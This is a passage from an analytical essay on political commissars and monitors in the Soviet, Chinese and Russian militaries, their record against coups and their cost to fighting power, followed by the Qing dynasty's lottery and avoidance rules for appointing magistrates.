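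By October 1942 the leadership had changed its view again. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) traced commissars to "a certain distrust" of the old military specialists and declared that the war had produced experienced and completely loyal commanders. Keeping commissars, it said, "can become a drag on the improvement of the administration of troops", and their position had become a false one. Deputy commanders for political work replaced them and received ordinary military ranks, and the best-qualified commissars were to move into command posts.

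### Trust and performance

These switches suggest that rulers add commissars when trust falls and drop them when performance matters more. The claim about trust fits the Soviet case fairly well. The leadership introduced commissars when it relied on officers from a class it considered an enemy, phased them out as party members took command, and restored them as it began to arrest its own generals. In the summer of 1941 it again had reason for alarm. *Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov 2022), a statistical study of Soviet soldiers, reports that missing or captured men made up half of all personnel losses in the war's first year.

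The part about performance fits the Soviet case badly. One-man command was introduced in 1925, in peacetime, when slow decisions did little harm. Commissars returned in July 1941, when the army's performance mattered more than at any time since the Civil War. August 1940 fits best, because the Presidium wanted to increase the commander's authority soon after a war in which the army had done poorly. In 1941 the leadership does not seem to have thought it was trading performance for control, since it presented the commissar as a help to an overburdened commander.

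Explaining the use of commissars by how much the leadership trusted its officers can be circular if the use of commissars is also the evidence for that trust. Party membership provides separate evidence for the 1920s, as do the arrests for 1937. For 1942 the separate evidence is mixed. Rozenas and colleagues describe how Order 227, issued in July of that year, required every front to form penal units for men accused of indiscipline, and blocking units to detain or execute soldiers who retreated. Less than three months later, the Presidium expressed full confidence in the commanders. The leadership may have come to trust its officers while trusting its soldiers less, or it may have found other means of control that were less disruptive.

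The army was also short of officers, including colonels, and using commissars as monitors kept some capable men from commanding regiments. TIME, reporting the abolition that October, interpreted it as a sign of Stalin's confidence in his officers' loyalty, but also noted that it would provide thousands of replacements for those killed over the summer. The decree supports the second point. The Presidium wrote that some commissars already commanded troops successfully and that many others could, either at once or after training.

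The Red Army fought much better in the year after October 1942, when the Presidium abolished the commissar's equal authority, than in the year before, but any effect of one-man command is mixed up with the effects of other changes. The abolition applied throughout the army at once, so no divisions kept their commissars for comparison. The penal units were new, and Order 227 extended the use of blocking units, which already existed. Lyall and Zhukov (2025), in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, date Stalin's order for blocking companies in rifle regiments to September 1941. Commanders had another year's experience, and former commissars were filling gaps in their ranks. Tyushkevich dates decisive Soviet superiority in equipment to the period that began in November 1942. Supervision also continued after the abolition. Political deputies stayed with the troops, and Lyall and Zhukov found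 that the secret police presence in army divisions grew during the war and peaked in 1945, when the army was deep inside Germany.

### Enemies or allies

Western scholars have disagreed about whether political officers really controlled commanders. The political scientist Roman Kolkowicz saw them as the party's means of controlling an officer corps that wanted professional autonomy. In RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966), he described overlapping and rival sources of authority. Party functionaries, political assistants and even his own subordinates could criticise a commander, and nobody told him exactly where he stood. According to Kolkowicz, party leaders knew this damaged morale and efficiency but accepted the damage for the sake of detailed control.

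In *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979), Timothy Colton concluded instead that political officers had become the commanders' allies far more than their overseers. Connolly, who cites Colton's book, explains how this could happen under one-man command. The commander was responsible for everything in his unit, including political training. The political officer ran the "socialist competition", a contest between units that helped decide whether the commander's unit counted as a success, and had a say in the commander's evaluation and next posting. The two men could therefore hurt each other's careers, and both did better if the unit did well.

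Much of the political officer's work also had little to do with loyalty. Connolly compares him to an American military chaplain because he advised soldiers on family and personal troubles. In many units, political officers spent a disproportionate amount of their time counselling young soldiers on hygiene and heavy drinking. Commanders had good reason to value someone who did this work for them.

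Some of Connolly's evidence is thin. He relies partly on short stories in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the army newspaper, in which commanders and political officers quarrel over training time or discipline and then reconcile. He calls the paper the political administration's main propaganda organ, so its stories were almost certain to end happily. The quarrels may be more informative than the reconciliations, since the editors had no obvious reason to invent them.

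The disagreement is partly about dates. The 1939 report in Papers Past describes officers who refused to mix with commissars at receptions and on manoeuvres. This hostility, which is easy to understand after the purge, is closer to Kolkowicz's picture. However, Kolkowicz and Colton both wrote mainly about later decades, when the political officer was the commander's subordinate and commanders had grown up under Soviet rule. For those decades, Colton's account seems more plausible as a description of daily life, because a deputy whose own promotion depended on the unit's results would not often report to Moscow that its training was faked.

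A political officer who helped his commander hide poor training might still report a plot. Hiding poor training benefits both men, whereas joining the commander in treason is an enormous risk for a reward that goes mostly to someone else. Political officers may therefore have been useful against betrayal even if they did nothing to stop padded reports. Colton's evidence of everyday cooperation cannot settle this, because treason is rare and plots that never start leave no record.

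### How well the monitors could judge

Commissars often began with little knowledge of the work they supervised, as Trotsky admitted in 1923. They learned a good deal on the job, which weakened the case for using them only as monitors. By 1942 the Presidium planned to turn many of them into commanders, though it thought some would need further training first.

The secret police had a harder task, because they were looking for disloyal opinions. According to Rozenas and colleagues, the NKVD, which had absorbed the Cheka's successor, had few means of identifying people with "anti-Soviet" views in the 1930s. It therefore arrested whole categories of people under numerical quotas, which local chiefs competed to exceed. Stalin told his subordinates that the killings would serve their purpose even if only 5 percent of the victims were real enemies. An NKVD officer, asked how the authorities chose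 whom to arrest and release, replied that it was chance.

In the earlier model's terms, the chance of a false accusation was so high that loyalty gave very little protection. Arrests like these could still frighten people, but Stalin could not learn from them which generals to trust.

### What fear did to soldiers

The best measurements of the effects of such pressure come from the Second World War. Rozenas and colleagues linked the personnel records of about 11.6 million soldiers born in Soviet Russia to files on more than two million prewar political arrests. They measured each man's exposure to repression by the number of arrests within 10 kilometres of his birthplace. They then compared soldiers from the same 25-by-25-kilometre square, assuming that the police chose their victims more or less arbitrarily within so small an area. They also compared places on either side of regional borders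 where the police on one side had been much more zealous.

They calculated the effect of going from no arrests nearby to 32, which is still a fairly low figure for the sample:

| Outcome | Average | Neighbouring birthplaces | Regional borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 points | +6.3 points |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 points | −1.8 points |
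| Medal for valour | 17.9% | −0.7 points | −3.1 points |

The estimates for flight and punishment are the least certain. Rozenas and colleagues explain the overall pattern with a model in which repression makes soldiers less willing to fight for the state but more afraid of its punishments. In the model, fear makes a reluctant soldier do what his orders require. A keen soldier would have done so anyway, so the main effect on him is that he stops doing more than he has to. In the version they published in 2024, Rozenas and colleagues also conclude that repression made soldiers more obedient but reduced their initiative.

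The army might instead have treated men from heavily repressed areas differently, by sending them to worse places or denying them medals. The researchers found no sign that these men missed promotions or went to units under heavier fire, and the pattern held among soldiers serving in the same unit at the same time. However, the researchers could not completely rule out discrimination.

Lyall and Zhukov studied coercion at the front. They followed 1,048 Soviet divisions month by month from June 1941 to May 1945 and counted the secret police officers in each division's special section, the wartime form of the special department. Divisions had ten of these officers on average. The officers could detain and punish deserters without a military tribunal, and they commanded the blocking companies behind the lines. Their comparison of divisions allowed for the usual level of losses in each unit,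 battle and month.

Doubling the number of secret police officers was associated with a 1.4 percentage point fall in the share of men reported missing and a 0.52 point rise in the share killed. In an average division, this amounted to about two fewer missing soldiers and three more deaths a month. The share of soldiers who received medals for valour fell by 0.34 points. The secret police sent more officers to units where they expected more men to run away, which should have made the deterrent effect harder to detect. They also sent more to units in close contact with the enemy, which might explain some of the extra deaths if the statistical adjustments did not fully account for it.

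Lyall and Zhukov also compared two similar divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in the autumn of 1941. The 168th had 57 secret police officers and the 90th had one. The 168th counterattacked repeatedly, sometimes without the artillery preparation that subordinates thought necessary, while the 90th recorded one counterattack in six weeks. In October, 34 percent of the 168th's recorded losses were deaths and 4 percent were prisoners, compared with 19 and 20 percent in the 90th. More of the 90th's men won medals, but many had fought hard to escape encirclement.

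The pattern also appears outside the Soviet Union. Across 75 wars between 1939 and 2011, Lyall and Zhukov found that countries using blocking detachments won 28 percent of the time and lost 42 percent, while countries without them won 37 percent and lost 30 percent. Armies that are already losing may be quicker to use such units, so the difference does not show that the units cause defeat.

For a ruler who wants to employ able people, the fall in initiative is the most worrying of these results, because a good general is valuable largely for seeing opportunities that his orders did not cover. But most of the soldiers in these studies were not generals, and neither study measures the effect of commissars. Rozenas and colleagues measured terror in the places where soldiers were born, and Lyall and Zhukov deliberately left political officers out of their count. The 90th Division had almost no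 secret police but did have a commissar, who co-signed the commander's report on 10 October 1941 that only 600 of their soldiers were still available for duty.

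## Political officers in China and Russia today, and their record against coups

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) copied the post of political commissar from the Soviet Red Army. It still treats the commissar as the commander's equal, a status the Soviet leadership abolished for good in 1942. The PLA serves the Communist Party and is not a national army in the usual sense. Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, traces the principle that "the Party commands the gun" to a party conference at Gutian in 1929. Xi Jinping, the party's leader, went to Gutian in 2014 to tell the army's political officers that the party's control needed strengthening.

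### How a Chinese regiment is run

A regimental commander cannot, on his own authority, hold an exercise on harder ground than usual or promote the captain who planned it. Each regiment has a party committee, and within it a standing committee of five or six leading members decides all "major issues", from training and logistics to political work. The commissar is usually its secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. Once the committee has voted, both men are supposed to accept the result. The commander then carries out the military part of the decision and the commissar the political part.

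*PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper, describes how exercise plans and promotions are approved. The staff drafts the plan for an exercise, the party committee reviews it, the political officer approves it on the party's behalf, and the commander gives the final approval. The commander can only recommend a promotion, which the political officer and the committee must approve.

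A Chinese commissar votes on whether a military plan is sound, which the Soviet commissar of 1918 did not do. He therefore shares the blame for a bad plan, as the Soviet commissar of 1941 did, and has the same reason to help hide a failure.

In an emergency, the commander may decide alone and report to the committee afterwards. According to the US Army paper, the political officer may do the same. Lim concedes that the word "emergency" is ambiguous. This is a problem for a ruler who fears a coup, because a general marching on the capital would claim there was an emergency. But he would still need his battalions to obey him, and battalions and companies have their own political officers. Platoons have no political officer but have a small party group.

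A commissar answers to the commissar at the next level up, not to the commander beside him. Accounts differ on how far he can affect the commander's career. Lim, relying on a 2020 study of the Chinese navy, writes that the commissar does not formally appraise the commander but gives the commander's superior his view of the commander's performance. According to the US Army paper, which cites a 2003 Chinese staff manual, he does not contribute specifically to the appraisal but does report on the commander's loyalty and obedience to party policy. Practice may have changed between 2003 and 2020, or may vary between services. The difference may matter little to the commander, since few superiors would promote a man whose commissar doubted his loyalty.

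The commissar also controls many of the offices that a plotter would need to evade. In the US Army paper's illustration of an American brigade reorganised on Chinese lines, the commissar's half of the headquarters includes the personnel and finance staff, the lawyers, the military police and counterintelligence. The Red Army kept counterintelligence separate from the commissars, but a Chinese commander who wins over his commissar may neutralise both, at least within the regiment.

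The PLA has tried to avoid the ignorance that Trotsky complained of in his first commissars. Many of its political officers started out as junior command officers. In 1988, when Chinese and Vietnamese forces clashed at Johnson South Reef in the South China Sea, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over from the captain and directed the fighting. Naval commissars now have to pass examinations in naval operations, and since 2018 they have been eligible to serve as "mission commanders". According to a 2021 analysis cited by Lim, five of the air force's past chief commissars had held senior commands before taking the post, and three went on to command the air force. Commissars with this experience can recognise a bad or suspicious plan. But they also come from the same profession as the officers they watch, have served with them, and may expect to take their jobs.

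### The case for two leaders

Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, thinks Western officers dismiss this system too quickly. He points out that most military decisions are not urgent and that commanders already consult their staff and deputies before making them. Disagreement between two leaders can expose a mistake that one alone would have missed. If they give conflicting spoken instructions, they can put their decisions in writing. He compares the pair to a father and mother, who may quarrel but are usually better for a child than one parent.

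American forces in Vietnam and the Middle East won battles without achieving the political goals of the wars. In his more ambitious argument, Lim suggests that a commissar could have helped commanders connect the fighting to those goals. The commissar could also have explained the purpose of the war to the soldiers, which most commanders are not trained to do. Western armies already accept outsiders who limit what commanders may do. Military lawyers tell them which operations are illegal, and diplomats attached to senior headquarters advise them on foreign policy.

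These comparisons leave out the features that make the Chinese commissar a monitor. An American military lawyer does not report on his general's loyalty or approve his promotions. Commissars would also be hard to fit into a democracy, where the army is supposed to obey whichever party wins an election. The winner would inherit officers whom the losing party had appointed to keep the army politically in line.

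Lim's proposal is much milder than the Chinese system. He would put political officers only at brigade or regiment level and above, perhaps make them one rank junior to the commander, and keep them from policing soldiers' opinions. The commander would have sole command, with the political officer as a well-informed adviser. This might well improve strategy, but it would do little to protect a ruler who distrusted his generals.

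The first objection to dual command is that two men and a committee decide more slowly than one man. If the two disagree in the middle of a battle, it is not obvious who prevails. Each may also go along with a decision he privately doubts to keep the peace, or subordinates may take sides. Lim himself lists all of these objections, along with the fear that a commander who is always watched will stop taking initiative. The US Army paper makes similar criticisms and suggests that American forces could exploit these weaknesses by aggravating tensions between commanders and commissars and slowing the committees down further. It also mentions that the PLA is looking into artificial intelligence to speed up its decisions.

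Some scholars doubt that the commander and commissar are equal in practice. Lim reports the political scientist You Ji's view that commissars have always been the junior partners, because commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committees and because modernisation has raised the standing of the fighting side. Lim considers the evidence uncertain. He illustrates how the pair should work together with a scene from *Operation Red Sea*, a 2018 film that the Chinese navy co-produced. A ship's commissar takes the captain aside, reminds him how much the safety of the civilians on board matters politically, and leaves him to decide. The scene is decent evidence of how the navy would like the relationship to look, but there is little evidence of how it works in combat, because China has not fought a large war since 1979.

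### The purges of 2023 to 2026

The US Army paper lists accountability among the system's strengths, on the grounds that a political officer makes corruption and abuse of power less likely. China's recent purges are a test of that claim. In July 2023 Xi replaced both the commander and the commissar of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles. Since then the purge has reached the Central Military Commission, the party committee at the top of the armed forces, on which six generals sat with Xi after the party congress of October 2022:

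| General | Post | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from 2023 | Dismissal, October 2023; expulsion from the party, June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspension, November 2024; expulsion, October 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expulsion, October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Investigation, January 2026; expulsion, September 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Investigation, January 2026; expulsion, September 2026 |
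| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman, October 2025; member of the Politburo, October 2026 |

Miao's fall matters most for monitoring because he ran the department that the army's political officers ultimately answered to. The allegations around him included corruption in promotions. The party expelled him along with eight other senior officers, including his deputy and the chief commissars of the army and the navy.

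The next expulsions removed the two most senior professional soldiers, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that the Politburo, the party's top governing body, approved the expulsions on 21 September. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reported that the charges also included dereliction of duty, and described Zhang as a close ally of Xi. According to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026), state media said the graft involved "exceptionally large sums of money".

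That left Zhang Shengmin as the commission's only member besides Xi. At a party meeting that ended on 29 October 2026, the leadership raised him to the Politburo, which had been without a soldier since the purge. Wu (2026) reports in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* that the same meeting adopted a resolution on discipline and corruption, and that analysts see the campaign widening to officials who merely perform badly. One of them, Mingda Qiu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, no longer considers it a campaign because it is "here to stay".

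### Failed monitoring or unwanted generals

One explanation of these events is that the monitors failed. Political officers approve promotions and keep the personnel files, so they are in a position to sell promotions. An officer who has bought his rank will not report the sale, and neither will a commissar who bought his own. If the allegations about Miao are true, the corruption was worst in the part of the army whose job included preventing it, and the commissars lower down had good reason to keep quiet. This would be collusion of the kind that Tirole modelled, except that the monitor ran the scheme himself instead of only taking a share of someone else's gain.

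Selling promotions would also have damaged loyalty. An officer who pays a patron for his post owes the patron more than he owes the ruler, and a patron who sells many posts builds the kind of personal following that monitors are supposed to detect early.

The other explanation is that Xi no longer trusted these men and used corruption as a convenient charge. The official language about Zhang Youxia and Liu supports this. The army's own newspaper said their expulsion had removed a political danger, according to PTI's *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026), which suggests that the case was about more than bribery. Ruberry (2026), in *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’*, places the two men in a long series of expulsions under Xi. Xi had appointed all six generals to the commission himself, so if five of them were unreliable,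 either he had misjudged them or they had changed.

The two explanations are compatible. Where graft is common, a ruler can find a true charge against almost any general, so the charge does not explain why he chose a particular one. To separate the explanations, outsiders would need to know whether equally corrupt officers kept their posts, or what Zhang Youxia and Liu did that was disloyal. The party has published neither. As in Stalin's case, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the inspectorate is catching many traitors or accusing many loyal men.

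Both explanations nevertheless count against the political officers. If Miao was guilty, the chief monitor was corrupt. If he was innocent, Xi either did not trust his own chief monitor or believed a false accusation against him. Commissars are worth having if they make it safe to employ able generals, but after three years of purges Xi evidently did not feel safe with the generals he had. Political officers may have supplied some of the evidence against those generals, in which case the system worked better in its lower ranks than at the top. But the discipline chief, whose inspectors watch both commanders and commissars, was the one who gained.

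The only general left on the commission is a monitor, which creates a difficulty because the commission has no other general who could report on him.

The purge has removed talented officers, including Zhang Youxia, who had fought against Vietnam. Few serving Chinese generals have seen any combat. By August 2026 newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to fill many other senior posts. In November observers were still working out who led the regional theatre commands, which would direct any joint operation. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) explained that they identified the new chiefs from their insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing.

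### Russia's deputies for political work

Russia revived its political officers in July 2018, when Vladimir Putin created a Main Military-Political Directorate in the defence ministry. According to a statement of May 2026, their number had more than tripled. Some of this increase probably just kept pace with the army, which has grown a great deal since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

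The officers' title is deputy commander for military-political work, and the resemblance is to the Soviet deputies who replaced commissars in October 1942, not to the commissars themselves:

| | Soviet commissar, 1918 | Chinese commissar today | Russian deputy since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Equal to the commander | Equal to the commander | Subordinate to the commander |
| Say over orders | Must countersign, but may block an order only on suspicion of treason | Votes on major decisions and approves plans for the party | No countersignature and no veto |
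| Party organisation behind him | Communist cells in the unit | Party committee, usually with him as secretary | None, since Russian law bans party activity in the armed forces |
| Main work | Watching former Tsarist officers | Political education, personnel, discipline and oversight | Morale, discipline and patriotic instruction |

A Russian commander does not need his political deputy's consent to retreat. The deputy, whose role has been reduced to morale, can complain through the directorate, but his daily work depends on the commander's goodwill, as it did in the late Soviet units that Colton and Connolly described. The Kremlin relies more on military counterintelligence for evidence of disloyalty. Russia kept this service from the Soviet system, and it is now a branch of the Federal Security Service (FSB), a successor to the KGB.

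The most serious armed challenge to Putin so far came from Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner group, a private army outside the regular chain of command. In June 2023 it seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow before Prigozhin called it off. Adding political officers to army regiments would have revealed little about the intentions of Wagner's leaders, so a ruler who relies on a rival force to balance his army has to monitor that force as well.

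### Do political officers prevent coups?

The best evidence that political officers help prevent coups comes from the Cold War. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey 2020) covers every dictatorship that had a great-power sponsor between 1946 and 2010. American, French or British sponsorship made no difference to how long a regime survived. Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse, which Casey attributes to fewer military coups. The Soviet Union imposed methods of preventing coups on its clients, while the Western powers offered no such help.

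The military never ousted a Soviet-backed regime, by Adam Casey's count, while coups against American-backed ones were too common to list, he said in Democracy Paradox's interview *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024). Both superpowers rebuilt their clients' armies to resemble their own. An American-trained army was professional and stood apart from politics, which made it a powerful rival to the government in a weak dictatorship. A Soviet-trained army had commissars alongside its commanders, secret police alongside both, and a drive to recruit officers into the ruling party.

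Casey thinks the secret policeman was at least as important as the commissar. The model of the vizier and the enemy suggests why two monitors might be much better than one. With one monitor, the able vizier's price was 1.8. A second monitor, equally good and independent, would raise it to about 3. Most of that gain would disappear if the two shared information and reached the same conclusions, or if one could silence the other. This is a reason to keep counterintelligence independent of the commissar, as the Soviets did. The Chinese apparently do not do this at regimental level.

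In a 2022 study of dictatorships from 1950 to 2010, the political scientist Austin Matthews concluded that political officers prevent coup attempts but do not defeat coups already under way. Plotters have to sound out colleagues, and the commissar may learn of any of these conversations. Once they move their tanks, the plot is no longer secret, and the commissar usually has no troops to stop them.

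Defeating a coup takes an armed force that will fight for the ruler. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, distrusted the army that American advisers were building for him, so he put cronies in top commands, created overlapping intelligence agencies and built up a paramilitary Civil Guard. In November 1960 his American-trained paratroopers rebelled and nearly succeeded, but the Civil Guard held them off until loyal units arrived. Diem purged the army further, which left more officers disgruntled, and three years later a coup with American support overthrew him. Half a dozen changes of regime followed within a couple of years. Diem's intelligence agencies had not reliably stopped officers from plotting.

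### Why more rulers do not use them

Few dictators have commissars, even though they seem to prevent coups. Casey argues that this is because officers hate the system, not least because the political appointee who countersigns a commander's orders may be far junior to him. A ruler who tries to impose it on an existing army may provoke the coup he is trying to prevent. Kwame Nkrumah tried in Ghana, and the army removed him in 1966.

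Casey sees three ways around this obstacle. A revolutionary movement can build its own army from nothing, with commissars in it from the start, as the Chinese Communists did. A foreign patron can impose the system. Or the ruler can try to impose it, face a coup attempt and survive by luck. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya was nearly overthrown in 1975. He tightened control after each coup attempt, until the army needed permission from military intelligence to get its own ammunition.

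This answer also weakens the statistical evidence. Rulers who failed while installing commissars do not appear among the regimes that have them, so those regimes will look safer than commissars alone would make them. Revolutionary parties also tend to last for other reasons, such as having leaders who fought together and destroyed their rivals. Casey's comparison partly avoids this problem, because the Soviet Union installed the system in some countries that had no revolution of their own. But it also stationed troops in several of those countries, and an officer in Budapest or East Berlin had to consider what the Soviet army would do if his coup succeeded. It is hard to say how much of the protection came from commissars and how much from Soviet troops. Commissars and secret police probably account for a good part of it, because there were no successful coups at all.

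Monitors inside the army also made it safe for a ruler to purge his own officers. According to Casey, Stalin executed 60 percent of the Red Army's most senior commanders, and no coup attempt followed, because security officers were already inside every unit. Xi has removed most of his high command without any visible resistance from the army. Gehlbach and his co-authors' theory implies that generals who can no longer threaten a coup are in danger of being purged.

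Non-communist regimes have also used political officers. *Considering the Lessons of the Cold War*, a Literary Hub extract from Casey's 2024 book, describes how revolutionary Iran attached clerics to its regular army, down to platoons or barracks. They vetted applicants to the military academies and headed ideological bureaus in their units. The Revolutionary Guards, built as a counterweight to the army, got a similar apparatus, with informers, and in 1984 the regime set up a separate intelligence ministry to dilute the Guards' power. Islamic State placed advisers on religious law beside its military commanders, down to the lowest units, and had a security service that its own members feared. In both cases clerics did what party members had done in the Red Army, judging officers against a doctrine and reporting to superiors of their own.

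### The price in fighting power

Soviet-backed armies were safer for their rulers, but some fought badly. Casey says Moscow never managed to make the Afghan army as capable as it wanted, and he describes Ethiopia as a similar case.

Political scientists usually study this problem as part of coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to stop his own armed forces from overthrowing him. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that such measures make soldiers worse leaders, discourage initiative and leave units less able to work together. They argue that the more a country coup-proofs relative to its opponent, the worse it does in battle. Two heavily coup-proofed armies can therefore fight each other for years without either being at an obvious disadvantage.

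The penalty may also depend on where the fighting is. Government troops tend to do worse the farther they are from the capital, and *Capital gains* (2026) argues that the strength of this effect depends on counterbalancing, the creation of rival armed forces that can check one another. A brigade an hour from the palace is also far more dangerous to the ruler than one on a distant frontier, so he has reason to control the two differently.

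In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge emphasises such differences within a single regime. She compares North with South Vietnam between 1963 and 1975, and Iran with Iraq between 1980 and 1988. According to War on the Rocks, her framework examines how an army promotes officers, how it trains, who makes decisions and how information is shared. A ruler who mainly fears a coup promotes loyal men, limits training, makes decisions himself and discourages officers from talking to one another. These precautions make plotting harder, but an army that follows them all will struggle to carry out a complicated attack. A ruler who has ambitions abroad and little to fear from his officers can do the opposite, even if he is a dictator.

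North Vietnam's record suggests that political officers don't in themselves make an army ineffective. Its forces had them throughout, and fought far more effectively than South Vietnam's, which had American training and a succession of presidents and generals afraid of one another. In Talmadge's terms, the North's leaders faced no serious threat from their own army, so they could promote good officers and let them use their judgement, even with commissars in place. The damage to an army seems to come from the other precautions against coups, which a frightened ruler may adopt with or without commissars.

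Iraq shows what can happen when a ruler relaxes such controls. When it invaded Iran in 1980, Saddam Hussein worried more about enemies at home than abroad. He had organised his army accordingly, and it could not win. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, uses captured Iraqi documents and newer histories to explain why the same army, under the same dictator, fought quite effectively later in the war. By then Iran could destroy his regime, and Saddam had come to see an incompetent army as more dangerous to him than a competent one. He loosened his controls, and in the spring of 1988 Iraqi forces took less than two days to recapture the Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years.

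Looser control cannot explain all of the improvement, because Iraq also had more weapons by then and used chemical weapons heavily against an exhausted enemy. But the timing is hard to explain unless coup-proofing had been hurting the army's performance. Saddam loosened control under threat, whereas Stalin brought commissars back in July 1941 when he faced a threat at least as grave. Saddam had had six years of war to learn which generals could fight and which would stay loyal, while Stalin had had less than four weeks.

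## Rotation and avoidance rules in imperial China

The emperors of the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) ruled 1,300 to 1,500 counties and could not have judged each magistrate individually, as Stalin and Saddam Hussein had to judge their generals. They instead based their rules on postings on the assumption that any magistrate might grow too close to the people he governed. A magistrate could not serve in his home province, his term was three years, and the law required most counties' magistrates to be chosen by lottery.

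### From the waiting list to a county

In 1800 Ma Qipeng, a forty-year-old from Shaanxi in the north-west, became magistrate of Juye through the monthly lottery outside Tiananmen Gate in Beijing. Juye is a county in Shandong, hundreds of kilometres east of his home province. Koss reconstructs his case in *Political Geography of Empire* from Ministry of Personnel files.

Ma had no examination degree. The regular way to qualify was to pass the provincial or national examinations, which mainly tested knowledge of the Confucian classics. But a man could also qualify through a senior official's recommendation, his father's rank, or a payment to the government. Ma had bought his qualification and paid extra to shorten the wait.

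Each month the ministry counted the vacancies and chose men for the draw from those waiting, following a fixed sequence of qualification types (Liu and Zhang 2023, *Merit-based Recruitment and Government Performance*). *Designing Heaven's Will* (Bó and Chen 2021) describes the draw. Officials sealed the names of the men and the jobs and put them into separate tubes. In public, with the censorate watching, a supervisor drew a man's name and then a county. If the county was in the man's home province, the supervisor set it aside and drew another. When he drew a county the man could take, he announced the match and put the rejected counties back.

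Ma therefore could not have become a magistrate in Shaanxi. A further Qing rule barred officials from posts within 500 li (just under 300 kilometres) of home, even across a provincial border. Officials also could not serve with a relative, or with their own teacher or student. According to Bó and Chen, the ban on the home province often kept officials from serving with relatives too, since most people's families came from one region. New appointees had an audience with the emperor, after which the court could change a posting that looked unsuitable.

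A magistrate in an average county was responsible for about 100,000 people. He collected taxes, judged lawsuits and criminal cases, and organised relief after floods and droughts. After three years his superiors evaluated him, and he could then be promoted, transferred or demoted. He could not be promoted if he missed the county's fixed tax target.

Qing regulations treated a plague of locusts as proof of the county magistrate's negligence and called for his removal. Gao and Campbell (2026), in *The Impact of Crises on the Careers of County Magistrates in Qing*, found that locust infestations and famines made magistrates more likely to leave the service. Floods, droughts and epidemics, for which blame was harder to assign, did not. Gao and Campbell conclude that the state enforced these rules until 1880 but not afterwards.

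Ma's later promotions suggest that he did well. But that same year, before Ma had proved himself, the governor of Shandong asked Beijing to give him back the right to choose Juye's magistrate. Koss thinks this was probably because a novice without a degree had just taken over a county on the Grand Canal, the waterway that linked Beijing to the south.

### Taking the choice away from officials

The ban on officials serving in their home regions dates from the second century, long before the lottery. A native official would have known the region better, but he would also have had ties to its leading families, and emperors saw local powers as a threat to the empire's unity.

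The way officials got their posts changed several times. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), candidates named the vacancies they wanted, in order of their degrees and examination results. From the late fourteenth century, the Ming dynasty's Ministry of Personnel assigned posts instead, to match the best candidates to the most important jobs. By the late sixteenth century, many people believed that factions and clans were exploiting the ministry's discretion, so in 1594 the Ming introduced the lottery, in which candidates drew sticks marked with job titles from a tube. Reports of tampering with the tubes soon followed, and the Qing later added the sealed names and the random drawing order.

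Each of these changes left a candidate with fewer people worth bribing. The lottery also spared the ruler from choosing between factions. In 1628 Chongzhen, the last Ming emperor, even drew lots to pick his grand secretaries, the senior members of his government, and told his ministers, "I ask for Heaven's will". An honest lottery also avoids the expense, described in Tirole's model, of outbidding anyone who might bribe the supervisor, because the man holding the tube of lots cannot influence the result.

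The lottery and the avoidance rule could conflict. Suppose there are two vacant county magistracies, one in Shandong and one in Hunan, and two candidates, one from Shandong and one from Henan. If the Henan man draws first and gets Hunan, the Shandong man cannot take the remaining post. He returns to the waiting list, and the Shandong county has no magistrate until a later round. If the Shandong man draws first, both posts can be filled, because he can only be assigned to Hunan, which leaves Shandong for the Henan man.

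In 1824 the court ordered that candidates with a home province to avoid should draw lots first. Bó and Chen prove that this change could never leave more posts empty, and would sometimes leave fewer. They also cite archival research on how long holders of the top degree waited to become magistrates. The average wait fell from about eight years in 1796–1820 to 5.5 years in 1821–1850, which was still longer than a magistrate's three-year term. The reform may not explain the whole fall, because the numbers of candidates and vacancies may have changed too.

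### Able men for difficult counties

Under the lottery, an able administrator was as likely as an incompetent one to get a dangerous county. Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Discretion, Talent Allocation, and Governance Performance*, quote the Song statesman Su Shi, who had already written that if appointments depended on people's judgement, men would openly lobby for posts, while if they depended on rules, good and bad officials would fare alike. In the seventeenth century, the scholar Gu Yanwu complained that the lottery gave counties to incompetent men. The busiest counties ruined one magistrate after another, and the constant replacements made the counties' problems worse.

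The Yongzheng emperor, who came to the throne in 1722, wanted better magistrates but could not simply abolish the lottery, because men who had passed the highest examination regarded a post as their right. In 1723 he exempted some counties on important waterways from the lottery, and later some on the coast. In 1728 Jin Hong, an official in the distant province of Guangxi, proposed a more systematic method. He argued that assigning posts without regard to ability could waste a very able man on a small county or send a weak one to an important county, where he was bound to fail.

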